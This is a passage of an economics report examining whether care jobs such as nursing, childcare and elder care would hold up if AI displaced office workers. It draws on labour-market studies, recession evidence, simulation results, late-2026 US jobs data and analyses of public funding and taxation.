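Public funding may help less when it is raised locally. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services in the years up to 2007. American schools rely partly on local taxes, so a school district can lose revenue when its town loses employers. Schools were still among the employers that later added jobs.

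### When well-paid customers spend more

The studies of robots and imports mostly concern factory workers, who are not the main buyers of nannies and restaurant meals. *Spillovers from high-skill consumption to low-skill labor markets* (Mazzolari and Ragusa, 2013) covers highly skilled customers whose pay was rising. They spend a larger share of their budgets on services that replace unpaid work at home, such as housework and cooking, because an hour of their time is worth more.

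The workers who provide these services are often among the worst paid. In 2005 these services employed 25 per cent of workers in the lowest-paid tenth, 19 per cent in the next tenth and 12 per cent in the third, according to *賃金格差の拡大は何をもたらすのか* (伊藤 2017), a Japanese review of the article.

Mazzolari and Ragusa compared local labour markets to see whether low-skilled workers did better where skilled workers' wages rose more. They estimate that skilled workers' extra demand for local services may explain a third of the growth during the 1990s in low-skill service jobs for workers without a college education.

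Pay and employment can rise for everyone in a booming city for other reasons, which is the main difficulty with their comparison. Their estimate also comes from a period when skilled wages were rising, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when those wages fall.

Their explanation still suggests that the effect could reverse sharply. A lawyer who loses a well-paid job has less money for a cleaner and more time to clean. An owner who gets rich from AI and whose income comes from shares has more money, but may also have more free time than the lawyer had while working. That owner would have less reason to hire someone to save time, but might do so for other reasons, such as comfort or status.

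### What happened when affluent customers stayed at home

In March 2020, many affluent Americans suddenly stopped buying services in person. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *How Did COVID-19 and Stabilization Policies Affect Spending and Employment?*, tracked the effects using data from private companies, broken down by postal area, industry and income group. They report in their project summary that businesses in the most affluent neighbourhoods lost more than half of their revenue. These businesses then laid off staff, particularly low-paid workers.

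This is good evidence that service workers can lose their jobs very quickly when a small group of rich customers stops spending, but poor evidence about what those customers would do if they lost income. High earners cut their spending most in areas with high infection rates and on services that required in-person contact, which suggests they cut back mainly because they were afraid of catching the virus. A household short of money would also have had reason to spend less on furniture and clothes, wherever it lived.

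Demand for local services may fall more slowly in an AI slump than it did in the first weeks of the pandemic, and take longer to recover. Households that have permanently lost a salary can't keep their savings and return to restaurants once the danger has passed, as those that only feared infection could. The pandemic also hit services directly, as in the model by Guerrieri and co-authors, whereas AI would first hit the jobs of service customers.

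### Childcare in recessions

Ordinary recessions are a better guide to the effects of lost income, and childcare does badly in them. Brown and Herbst (2022), in *Childcare over the Business Cycle*, found that American childcare is substantially more exposed to the business cycle than other low-wage industries. It also shrinks more in downturns than it grows in upturns, and childcare employment takes longer to recover than employment in the rest of the economy.

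Parents who take a child out of nursery when they lose a job may not send the child back as soon as they find work, especially if a grandparent has taken over. A closed nursery also takes time to reopen, because it needs premises, permission to operate and enough families to cover its costs. These are plausible reasons for the slow recovery, but Brown and Herbst measured only the overall pattern.

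Childcare jobs therefore depend on parents' jobs even when no machine can look after the children. Usually only a small minority of parents lose their jobs in a recession. If AI permanently removed a much larger share of office jobs, childcare could shrink more than it does in a recession, and there would be no general recovery to reverse the decline.

### Hospitals and nursing homes in recessions

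Recessions affect hospitals less, mainly because Medicare and Medicaid keep paying when wages fall. People also still get ill when they are out of work, whereas out-of-work parents have less need for a nursery place. The growing number of old people adds to demand even in recessions. American health care kept adding jobs during the recession of 2007 to 2009, while the economy as a whole lost millions.

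This protection is incomplete, because people who lose an employer's insurance may put off treatment and Medicaid doesn't cover everyone with a low income. Health care grew in one recession, but the recession may still have slowed its growth.

Public funding doesn't guarantee nursing homes a steady income. Konetzka, Lasater and colleagues (2017), in *Are Recessions Good for Staffing in Nursing Homes?*, found that nursing-home revenue falls as unemployment rises. Possible reasons are that more families look after relatives themselves and that more residents run out of savings and switch to Medicaid, which generally pays homes less than private customers do.

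As unemployment rises, the homes also employ fewer registered nurses and more licensed practical nurses, who have less training and lower pay. The increase in practical nurses is larger in big homes, for-profit homes and homes that already had more staff. The total number of nurses could therefore stay the same or rise even as the homes replace better-paid nurses with lower-paid ones.

### Why care staff become easier to find

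When other employers stop hiring, care employers find it easier to recruit. Werner (2016), in *Are recessions good for staffing in hospitals and nursing homes?*, describes earlier research in which people with nursing qualifications return to the profession as other opportunities disappear. Brown and Herbst found that when unemployment is high, workers at childcare centres have more education and experience on average, and fewer of them leave.

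US nursing homes replace more than half of their nurses every year, according to the Upjohn Institute's *When nurses leave nursing homes, patient care suffers even more than suspected*. Researchers at Georgetown University Medical Center found that the homes' quality of care improves in recessions and worsens when the economy is strong, probably because keeping staff is easier when other jobs are scarce.

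Sean Huang, one of the Georgetown researchers, told the trade publication McKnight's that nursing homes have little room to raise pay in good times. Other businesses can charge customers more to cover higher wages, but Medicare and Medicaid pay for many nursing home residents, and a home can't raise the price those programs pay on its own.

Recessions weaken the Baumol effect because care homes no longer have to match other employers' offers to fill posts. Residents may get better care as a result, but carers have less power to bargain for higher pay. These studies measure staffing and quality more than wages, so they don't show how far pay would fall if the slump never ended.

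In a recession, more people apply for care jobs. A publicly funded home with a waiting list can make full use of the extra applicants, but a childcare centre gains less from them if it has too few children to hire anyone. The same recession can therefore help some care employers hire better staff while forcing others to close.

### Why local losses don't add up to a national loss

These comparisons all measure how much worse one place did than another, so multiplying the effect of robots or imports in one town by the number of towns doesn't give the total effect. Suppose two regions of equal size differ only in that one automates its offices. In each row of this invented example, employment in the automating region ends up three percentage points lower than in the other.

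| What else happens | Exposed region | Other region | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3% | 0% | −1.5% |
| People and spending move to the other region | −2% | +1% | −0.5% |
| The other region loses sales as well | −5% | −2% | −3.5% |

A study comparing the two regions would find the same three-point difference in every row, even though the national loss is seven times as large in the last row as in the second.

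Faber and colleagues found that robots reduced local populations mainly because fewer people moved in, and hardly at all because more people left. They estimate almost four fewer working-age arrivals for each robot. Those people presumably lived elsewhere and used the nurseries and restaurants there, so part of what looks like a loss of service jobs was a change in where those jobs were. If AI reduced office work in every city at once, moving would help less.

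Trade can have the same effect. Robots make cars cheaper for buyers all over the country, and the owners' profits support spending wherever they live. When Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for these gains, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.39, and wages by 0.42 per cent instead of 0.77. The loss per robot falls from about six jobs to 3.3.

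These national figures depend much more on assumptions than the local ones do. For example, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that robots cut production costs by 30 per cent. They also assume that markets always clear, which rules out any general shortage of spending.

Trade can also spread the losses to other regions, as in the last row. Laid-off workers buy fewer cars and holidays, many of which come from elsewhere. A comparison between regions leaves out any such loss that affects them all equally. It also leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods for everyone, so it can understate or overstate the net loss.

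Federal money makes local services look more secure than they would be in a national slump. Residents of the zones exposed to robots drew more Social Security retirement and disability benefits and other government transfers, paid for mostly by taxpayers elsewhere.

Suppose a region with 2 per cent of the country's people and income loses $10 billion in wages, and the federal government replaces $4 billion of it with money from an equal tax on incomes everywhere. The region's residents pay about $80 million of the tax, and the rest of the country pays the other $3.92 billion. Local nurseries and shops keep many of their customers. If all 50 such regions suffer the same loss, the government needs $200 billion and has no unaffected region to collect it from.

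The money could still come from the owners whose profits have risen, or from borrowing. A central bank can also cut interest rates in response to a national slump, which it can't do for a single region. The national loss could therefore be smaller than in the local studies if governments act, and larger if they don't.

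## Displaced workers entering care and other remaining jobs: simulations and current data

Even if governments or rich owners keep up demand for care, care workers' pay can fall because laid-off office workers apply for the same jobs. The size of this crowding effect depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay:

percentage change in care pay = (D − S) ÷ (e + f)

D is the percentage rise in demand for care workers at the old wage, and S is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to work at that wage. When pay falls by 1 per cent, employers hire e per cent more people and f per cent of workers drop out.

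Suppose the elasticity of demand for care workers with respect to pay (e) is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply (f) is 1. If 10 per cent more people want care jobs at current pay and demand stays the same, pay falls by 6.7 per cent and employment rises by 3.3 per cent. If demand also rises by 10 per cent, pay stays the same and all the newcomers find work.

Many workers could move into the remaining jobs. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers make up 62 per cent of American employment. If one in 20 of them moved into other occupations, employment in those occupations would rise by about 8 per cent.

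### What keeps office workers out of care

A laid-off accountant would need years of study and a licence to become a registered nurse, but could start as a care assistant after a short course. Displaced workers would therefore crowd first into the care jobs that require the fewest qualifications and pay the least.

In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) model the Australian economy and assume that pay affects people's choice of occupation more than their choice of qualification. In their model, if an occupation's pay rises by 10 per cent relative to the alternatives, the number of suitably qualified people who choose it rises by 21 per cent relative to the number who choose those alternatives. If pay rises by 10 per cent in all the jobs open to people with a particular qualification, the relative number who get that qualification rises by only about 7 per cent.

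Most unemployed office workers who find a job find another office job. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses American survey data from 2010 to 2019. It classes management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive occupations. Of the unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, only 19 per cent took one outside this group. The figure was 28 per cent for sales and office workers, who include call-centre staff, and 10 per cent for managers and professionals.

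Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate that changing occupation is as bad for the average worker as losing 29 per cent of their wage. A clerk who would earn much less as a care assistant may spend months looking for office work first. Some displaced workers may also live far from care homes that are hiring.

Age also affects workers' ability to change occupations. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, measure how readily Americans move between routine and non-routine occupations when relative pay changes. On their scale, 1 means that workers cannot move. They estimate 5.4 for young workers, 3.0 for the middle-aged and 1.4 for older workers, though only the estimate for older workers is at all precise.

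These barriers protect carers' pay partly by keeping other people out of work. They may weaken if office pay falls far enough to make a care assistant's wage look attractive. Students choosing a first career also have no old occupation to give up. When American towns added service jobs after losing factories to Chinese imports, most of those jobs went to young adults and immigrants. Extra competition for care jobs may likewise come more from young people who would otherwise have become clerks than from laid-off clerks.

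### How much newcomers could reduce pay

Korinek and colleagues simulate the American economy up to 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. The table compares pay with what it would have been without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive jobs, since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
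| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the other occupations take on roughly 13 per cent more workers and still pay a third more. Tasks in the model don't easily replace one another, so cheap cognitive work raises demand for the tasks done alongside it. For example, a construction firm that gets its designs and permits for almost nothing would need more builders.

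Pay also rises because few displaced workers switch to other kinds of work. In the 2010s, an unemployed cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work was about 17 per cent as effective as searching for cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 4 per cent in the extreme scenario, reasoning that switching is harder when many people try it at once.

The 34 per cent pay rise for people in less exposed jobs depends heavily on other people's difficulty in joining them. The model's equations imply that if workers could move freely, these jobs would have 39 per cent more workers and everyone would earn the same wage, about 7 per cent above its level without AI.

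The rise in pay elsewhere also depends on how quickly office pay falls. If office pay adjusts at once, it drops by 42 per cent, few people lose their jobs, and pay elsewhere ends up 70 per cent higher. If office pay hardly adjusts, firms lay off more people, more of them look for other work, and pay elsewhere rises by only 21 per cent.

Carpena and Galle study how such moves spread the effects of AI across occupations. In a simplified version of their model:

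change in relative pay = (σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative cost

Here σ measures how easily machines replace workers within an occupation, ψ how strongly customers respond when its product gets cheaper, and κ how easily workers move between occupations. Suppose AI makes clerical work 10 per cent cheaper relative to other work. With a σ of 2.1, the paper's value for administrative services, and a ψ of 1.34, clerical pay falls relative to other pay by 3.0 per cent if κ is 1.4, but by 1.2 per cent if κ is 5.4. When some clerks leave, pay falls less for those who stay, but the clerks who leave push down pay in the occupations they enter.

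In Carpena and Galle's full simulation, real pay rises in all nine occupational groups, from 3.5 per cent for scientific technicians to 4.8 per cent for mechanics and transport workers. The rise for low-skill services, the group closest to care assistants, is near the top of that range. But Carpena and Galle base the size of AI's effect on an experiment in which GPT-4 helped consultants finish tasks 25 per cent faster, so their results are a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do a consultant's whole job.

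### When AI makes the work easier

AI can also increase competition for jobs by reducing the skill they require, an effect Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. For example, an AI tool that shows care workers which symptoms need a doctor could let them do part of a nurse's job without a nurse's training.

Althoff and Reichardt fit a model to the skills and careers of Americans in a long-running survey and use language models to estimate which tasks AI could automate, speed up or simplify. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent, and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 per cent. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most.

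Crowding is mild for health workers who diagnose and treat patients. Their number rises by 11 per cent and their pay by 27 per cent, just below the average for all workers.

Radiologists are an example of a workforce that has grown while its relative pay has fallen. Between 2016 and 2024, as radiology departments adopted AI, the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 23 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all workers. Their pay rose by 30 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for all workers. This pattern is what we would expect if AI had simplified the work, but other changes in radiology could also explain it.

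An occupation's average pay can fall without anyone taking a pay cut. If a nursery pays ten experienced workers $20 an hour and hires five beginners at $16, its average falls to $18.67. Data that follow individual workers can distinguish this change in the mix of workers from crowding that forces experienced staff to accept less.

Licences limit how far simplification can help workers enter new jobs, since people still need a licence to practise as a nurse even if AI makes nursing easier. The cost of adopting AI matters even more. When Althoff and Reichardt assume that this cost equals about a quarter of a worker's output, as they estimate from current adoption, the average wage gain shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

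### Care compared with the trades

Lennox and Dixon's simulation covers 97 Australian occupations over roughly 20 years. GDP ends up 29.8 per cent higher than without generative AI, and the labour share falls from 60.0 to 52.4 per cent. The simulation holds the total number of workers at 17.3 million, so the table shows only how workers move between occupations.

| Occupational group | Effect of AI on employment |
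|---|---|
| Technicians and trades | +124,000 |
| Machine operators and drivers | +75,000 |
| Labourers | +52,000 |
| Managers | +42,000 |
| Services, including carers and hospitality staff | −4,000 |
| Sales | −23,000 |
| Professionals, including teachers and nurses | −78,000 |
| Clerical and administrative | −187,000 |

The small net change in service jobs combines much larger gains and losses. AI and other machines eliminate 228,000 jobs, economic growth adds 307,000, and a shift in spending towards other industries' products eliminates another 82,000.

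That shift happens because the economy has to pay for a lot of new equipment. Investment rises from 34.5 to 40.7 per cent of GDP, so household consumption grows by only 16.2 per cent. Builders and miners benefit from the investment and from higher exports, while health care, education and other industries that mainly serve consumers get a smaller share of spending. This pattern fits the prediction that AI profits will go into data centres instead of nurseries, although the model produces it without any change in people's tastes.

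These figures are differences from a projection to 2050 that leaves out generative AI. Australia could therefore have many more carers in 2050 than now, for reasons such as ageing, even if AI adds none.

The trades also do better than care in Althoff and Reichardt's results for the United States, which rank 22 occupational groups by growth in total wages. Cleaning and building maintenance, construction, and repair work are the top three. Education is sixth, personal care seventh, health-care support eleventh and health practitioners thirteenth.

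Korinek and colleagues' division of the workforce is less useful for comparing care jobs. Teachers, nurses and therapists are in the cognitive group with software engineers, and their pay falls by 11.5 per cent in the extreme scenario. Nursery workers and care assistants are in the other group with electricians, and their pay rises by 33.6 per cent. Hospital nurses do a lot of physical work, so the cognitive group's result probably understates how well they would do.

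### Customers the simulations leave out

All four models are better at showing where workers go than what happens to the businesses those workers used to buy from. Korinek and colleagues state that their model can't produce a slump in which layoffs reduce demand and cause more layoffs. Lennox and Dixon's model has a single household that receives both wages and profits, so when money moves from clerks to shareholders, the same customer still spends it. Althoff and Reichardt's model leaves out unemployment and income from capital.

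In Carpena and Galle's model, machines cost only the goods used to make them, so their owners earn no profit. All income left after paying for the machines goes to workers. The model therefore excludes, by assumption, the possibility that AI makes owners rich and nursery customers poor.

The omission affects the extreme scenario most. In that scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, but cognitive workers' total earnings are 31 per cent lower, and other workers' are higher by nearly the amount that cognitive workers lose. A nursery in a business district depends on cognitive workers. Its staff would get the predicted pay rise only if builders, drivers and owners wanted roughly as much paid childcare as the office workers had.

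### American jobs data in late 2026

Health care and social assistance, which include hospitals, care homes and nurseries, accounted for 107 per cent of America's net job growth between August 2024 and August 2026, according to *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), published by AI, Work and the Economy. AI, Work and the Economy is a personal website that tracks economic data, with some text written by an AI model, so its calculations carry less weight than an official release.

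Care's share of net job growth can exceed 100 per cent because employment fell elsewhere. Private employers outside care added only 1,000 jobs in two years, and governments shed 92,000 as federal cuts outweighed state and local hiring. These numbers imply that care added about 1.4 million jobs and the whole economy about 1.3 million.

The fall in employment outside care came from government cuts, so it is not evidence that workers are moving from automated jobs into care. Office employment is roughly flat, which the site classes as normal, so there is no sign yet that office workers are leaving in large numbers.

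In the latest figures, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took 78,000 off the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employment changed little or not at all in every major industry, according to the official release reported in Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Care had been adding nearly 60,000 jobs a month, so its growth seems to have slowed too. One month is too short to establish a trend, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links employers' caution to high interest rates and inflation.

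The unemployment rate was only 4.0 per cent in November, but it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell by 0.6 percentage points in June, after staying between 83 and 84 per cent since 2023.

Labour's share of American business output is at its lowest since records began in 1947, according to *AI, Work and the Economy*. In one year it fell by about 3.4 per cent of its previous level. That is about half the fall of 6.5 per cent by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, though the two measures of the labour share differ. AI may have contributed, but profits can also grow faster than wages for other reasons, such as high oil prices. Total pay still rose if output grew by more than about 3.5 per cent.

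The clearest signs of displacement concern young people. Carpena and Galle cite a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found sizeable relative declines in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Other studies they cite found fewer job advertisements and less freelance work in occupations that AI can easily automate. These studies measure the jobs that young people are not getting. Researchers would need records of individual careers to tell whether those young people are training as nurses, working in restaurants or out of work.

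### What else could explain the growth in care jobs

Care employment can grow because there are more patients, more public money or more applicants. Figures on vacancies and pay can help distinguish these causes.

| What changes | Care jobs | Care vacancies | Care pay relative to other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More old people, or more public money for care | Rise | Rise | Rises |
| Displaced workers apply for care jobs | Rise | Fall | Falls |
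| Stricter immigration rules reduce the number of carers | Fall | Rise | Rises |
| Laid-off customers stop buying care | Fall | Fall | Falls |

Job growth alone fits either of the first two rows. Ageing and public money are the more natural explanation for most of the growth, because health care was adding jobs long before generative AI, even in recessions.

AI could still be increasing the number of applicants for care jobs. If so, vacancies should be falling even as care homes and hospitals hire more people, and care pay should be growing more slowly than pay elsewhere. Vacancies may be the better indicator, because where Medicare or Medicaid sets the price of care, pay can grow slowly even without extra applicants.

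Several of these changes can happen together. Stricter immigration rules and an ageing population both push up vacancies and pay, but stricter rules reduce care employment while ageing increases it. If displaced office workers fill the posts that immigrants would have taken, care employment and pay could look normal even though AI and immigration policy were each having a large effect. Comparing towns with many office jobs exposed to AI to towns with few would help isolate AI's effect, as similar comparisons did in the studies of robots and imports.

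None of these figures can show how care would fare after a collapse in labour income, because no such collapse has happened. Care has grown while most parents who use nurseries still have salaries, employers still pay for health insurance, and taxes on wages still help to fund Medicare, conditions that a collapse would remove.

It is also too early to distinguish mild forecasts from severe ones using the data. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. An unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent in late 2026 is compatible with all three.

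### Expectations for 2030 and beyond

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how hard it would be to find new work. The median respondent expected someone displaced by AI to take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with the three months a job search normally takes.

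They then ran their model separately on the answers of each person who answered every question. In the median result, cognitive employment falls by 4.2 per cent by 2030, and pay in other occupations, including care assistance and childcare, is 6.4 per cent higher than without AI. For the middle half of respondents, that pay gain ranges from 1 to 22 per cent. The model derives these wage figures from the public's views about technology, so they depend on its assumption that customers keep spending.

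*AI, Work and the Economy* is much more pessimistic. In its central case, 10 per cent of the American workforce is out of work by the end of 2028. If, as the paper argues, AI is already displacing workers and a stock-market bust is coming, the figure is 14 to 16 per cent. If firms also automate twice the usual share of the jobs they cut, it reaches about 46 per cent by mid-2032. At that level, care employers would have far more applicants than they could hire, and many of their customers would be out of work.

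## Public payment for care

If a government pays the bill, a care home can keep its residents after their families lose their incomes. Public insurance pays some or all of the cost when a person needs care, as long-term care insurance does in Germany. A subsidy lowers the price for everyone who uses a service. Direct provision means that a government runs the service itself and charges little or nothing, as with most public schools.

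A scheme's rules determine whether it keeps paying for care when customers lose their jobs. *Universal Childcare, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being* (Baker, Gruber and Milligan, 2005) describes a programme in Quebec, Canada, that offered childcare for $5 a day whether or not the parents worked, so a laid-off clerk could keep their child's place. If a scheme covers only working parents, a nursery loses the subsidy as well as the fee when those parents lose their jobs.

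The US federal budget law of July 2025 is due to require many working-age adults on Medicaid to show, from January 2027, that they spend 80 hours a month on work, study or volunteering. People who lose their jobs to AI could therefore lose their health insurance too. The rule doesn't apply to people over 64 or to many people with disabilities, so it threatens hospitals' income more than nursing homes'.

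### Care budgets and taxes on wages

Public payment makes demand for care depend less on the customer's own wage, but the money often comes from taxes on everyone's wages. German long-term care insurance, for example, is funded by payroll contributions, which in 2024 were 4 per cent of pay for employees without children and 3.4 per cent for those with children (Hackmann, Heining and colleagues, *Health Insurance as Economic Stimulus?*, 2025). If total wages fell by a quarter, a contribution of 3.6 per cent would have to rise to 4.8 per cent to raise the same amount. The higher rate would also make workers more expensive compared with machines.

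The BDA, the German employers' association, wants to replace these contributions with premiums that don't depend on income. Employers have an interest in this because they pay half the contributions. Revenue from such premiums wouldn't shrink with wages, but laid-off workers would owe as much as before unless the government helped them pay.

Japan relies less on payroll. National, prefectural and municipal governments pay half the cost of its long-term care insurance from general revenue, and premiums from people over 40 cover the other half (Kondo, 2019, *Impact of Increased Long-Term Care Insurance Payments on Employment and Wages*). General revenue includes taxes on profits and consumption, but also income tax on wages.

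### Whether a richer society can pay

Baumol thought that rich countries could afford care however expensive it became. In *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry* (1995), he assumed that American health care and education would keep getting more expensive at the rates of the time, and that people would keep using them in the same proportion to everything else. Health care would then grow from 12 per cent of GDP in 1990 to more than 35 per cent in 2040, and education from under 7 per cent to nearly 30 per cent.

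Americans would still have more of everything, because rising productivity lets the same hours of work produce more. Baumol assumed productivity growth of 2 per cent a year, which would multiply the output of every good and service by 2.7 over 50 years. The lecture gives a figure of more than 3.5, which would take growth of about 2.5 per cent. He wrote in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that the main threat to this future is the illusion that society can't afford it.

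Governments can fall for this illusion because their costs may rise faster than their revenue. Suppose inflation is 4 per cent, the cost of a city's services rises by 6 per cent a year, and its tax base grows only slightly faster than inflation. The city then has to keep raising tax rates or cutting services, even if its residents are getting richer. According to the lecture's foreword, Baumol feared that politicians would make arbitrary cuts to publicly funded care to keep taxes down. He preferred regulated private insurance, with the government paying for people who would otherwise have none. But if AI cut wages, many more people would need the government to pay for their insurance.

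Baumol's argument also assumes that people's incomes rise with productivity. *The Cost Disease*, an Incidental Economist blog post about his later book, points out that wages have to rise too. A commentator in The American Conservative questions who Baumol means by "we" when he says we can afford care, since most of the productivity gains may go to the richest people. The government can address this objection by taxing those gains and spending the money on care.

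Andersen and Kreiner (2016) showed that a government facing the cost disease can adjust income tax to preserve public services without making any household worse off, even when some people earn more than others. Average tax rates rise at every level of income. But their model has no capital, so it doesn't cover a shift of income from workers to owners of capital who pay lower tax rates.

### What automation does to the budget

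Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, add capital to the problem. Their budget equation measures everything as a share of value added, which is roughly GDP:

deficit = S − t_L × L − t_K × (1 − L) − t_C × (1 − S) − other items

S is spending on public services and L is the labour share. t_L, t_K and t_C are the tax rates on labour income, capital income and private consumption. The deficit leaves out interest on government debt.

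The model by Bastani and colleagues has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers health, social care, education, public administration and defence. Its values are set to match the 27 countries of the European Union in 2023. Public services made up 18.3 per cent of value added. Employees received 78 per cent of the value added in public services and 46 per cent in the market sector. The average tax rate was 37.0 per cent on labour income and 19.6 per cent on capital income. At these rates, governments lose €17.40 in tax for every €100 that moves from wages to capital.

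In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Automating a task initially saves 20 per cent of its cost. Tax rates stay the same, everyone has a job, and firms can rent as many machines as they want at a constant price. Bastani and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

The result depends on how much the government provides. It might expand services to match what households would buy if they paid the cost themselves, or it might keep the number of school places, treatments and hours of care fixed. The employment figures in the table are calculated from the model's equations.

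| Change in the benchmark | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Amount of public services | +11.3% | 0% |
| Jobs in public services | +6% | −4% |
| Effect of spending on the deficit | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Effect of the tax base on the deficit | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

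If public services expand with demand, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, even though the economy is 12 per cent larger. If services stay fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 points and private consumption grows by 17 per cent, but people get no more schooling or care.

A government could also choose something in between. In this fairly mild scenario, public services can grow by 7.3 per cent at existing tax rates without adding to the deficit. That implies about 2.6 per cent more public-service jobs, which is fewer than people want.

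### Why the tax base matters more than the Baumol effect

When services follow demand, about nine-tenths of the rise in the deficit comes from the tax base. Automation lowers the labour share by about 4.5 percentage points, and each point of decline reduces tax revenue by 0.174 points, for a total of 0.79 points. Governments still collect more tax than before, but their revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

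The Baumol effect adds less than 0.1 points. Wages rise by only 2.8 per cent, and machines do some of the work in public services, so the cost of providing a given service rises by 1.5 per cent relative to other goods. People then want slightly less of it, so spending on public services rises by about 0.5 per cent relative to private consumption. Because workers receive little of the growth, care doesn't get much more expensive, but taxes on wages don't bring in much more money either.

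The increase in the deficit ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia. The increase depends mostly on the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, and little on the size of the public sector.

The benchmark leaves out two things that could matter more than the Baumol effect. Unemployment would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. Governments could also change how they set pensions and other cash benefits, which the benchmark assumes will grow as fast as the economy. If these grew only as fast as wages, governments would save about 1.5 points, more than enough to cover the larger deficit, but pensioners' incomes would fall behind economic growth.

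Wages could also fall. Bastani and colleagues consider a case in which the amount of capital is fixed, so displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks without extra machines to work with. Wages then drop by 9 to 10 per cent. If services follow demand, the deficit rises by only 0.47 points, partly because the government can pay carers less.

A larger shift of income would be much harder to manage. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for the United States, the labour share is about 14 percentage points lower than in their modest one. At EU tax rates, a fall of that size would cost governments about 2.5 per cent of value added, not counting any spending on the unemployed.

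### When the owners live abroad

European governments may find it harder to tax the gains from AI if American or Chinese firms own the systems. Bastani and colleagues consider a case in which foreign investors pay for all the extra machines and so receive about a fifth of all capital income. If governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, whether services follow demand or stay fixed. The foreign owners then pay no capital tax in Europe and no European consumption taxes on what they spend elsewhere.

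If governments instead tax capital where firms use it, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when they stay fixed. Funding for a care home in Slovakia could therefore depend on whether the Slovak government can tax the income of a data centre's owners in California.

### Jobs that public money created

Germany's long-term care insurance created many jobs. Before 1995, only people who passed a means test received public help with the cost of care. The new insurance covered everyone who needed care and paid about 60 per cent of the cost of a nursing home. Hackmann and colleagues compared areas where few people had received help before the change with areas where many had. Where the share of patients with insurance rose by 10 percentage points more, nursing homes gained an extra four workers per 1,000 people aged 65 and over, an increase of 12 per cent.

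The reform gave insurance to nearly 69 per cent of people who needed care. If its effect on employment grew in proportion to coverage, it added close to 300,000 jobs and almost doubled the nursing-home workforce. This estimate is a large extrapolation from differences between regions, but the number of jobs clearly rose.

Most importantly for an economy with many displaced workers, the nursing homes took few people from other industries. Many of their new staff had been unemployed or outside the labour force. Hackmann and colleagues warn that this result depends on conditions in Germany at the time, when unemployment averaged 7.4 per cent and relatively few women were in the labour force. If more people had already had jobs, the nursing homes would have taken more workers from other employers. AI could create similar conditions by putting people out of work, although former office workers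 might be less willing to take nursing home jobs.

Quebec's programme also expanded care, and the number of regulated childcare places more than doubled between 1997 and 2005. However, about a third of the newly reported use came from mothers who already worked and had informal arrangements, such as leaving a child with a relative. Some of the new jobs therefore replaced care that people were already providing, often informally.

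Dillender found that US health-care employers advertised more vacancies and hired more people when Medicaid expanded, according to Hackmann and colleagues. Hiring will probably fall if the work requirement removes people from the programme, but employers may not cut staff as quickly as they added them.

Paying more for the same care seems to do less for employment than paying for more people to receive care. In 2012 Japan changed the prices its insurance paid for care by between −2.8 and +4.2 per cent, depending on the area and service. Kondo found that providers received more money where prices rose but didn't employ more people. The price changes were small, and Japan was already short of carers. Kondo notes that American studies have tended to find more staff in nursing homes after Medicaid raised its rates.

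### Public money and pay

In Germany, wages didn't rise for new or existing nursing-home workers, even as the industry grew rapidly. Employers didn't need to offer more because enough people wanted the work at the existing wage. Office workers displaced by AI could hold down care wages in the same way.

In Quebec, childcare workers' average pay rose by 38 to 40 per cent over four years because the provincial government, separately from its childcare subsidy, raised wages to make the job more attractive. The subsidy alone might have had a much smaller effect.

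Higher payments to employers don't necessarily reach their staff. Kondo found no rise in Japanese care workers' monthly pay after the price increases, although there are signs that they received larger bonuses a year later. *Aging and Wages of Long-term Care Workers*, a study of Japan from 2002 to 2017, found that prefectures with older populations have a larger share of their workers in health and care but lower wages. Wages in other industries may be low there too, but greater need for care has evidently not been enough to make care pay well.

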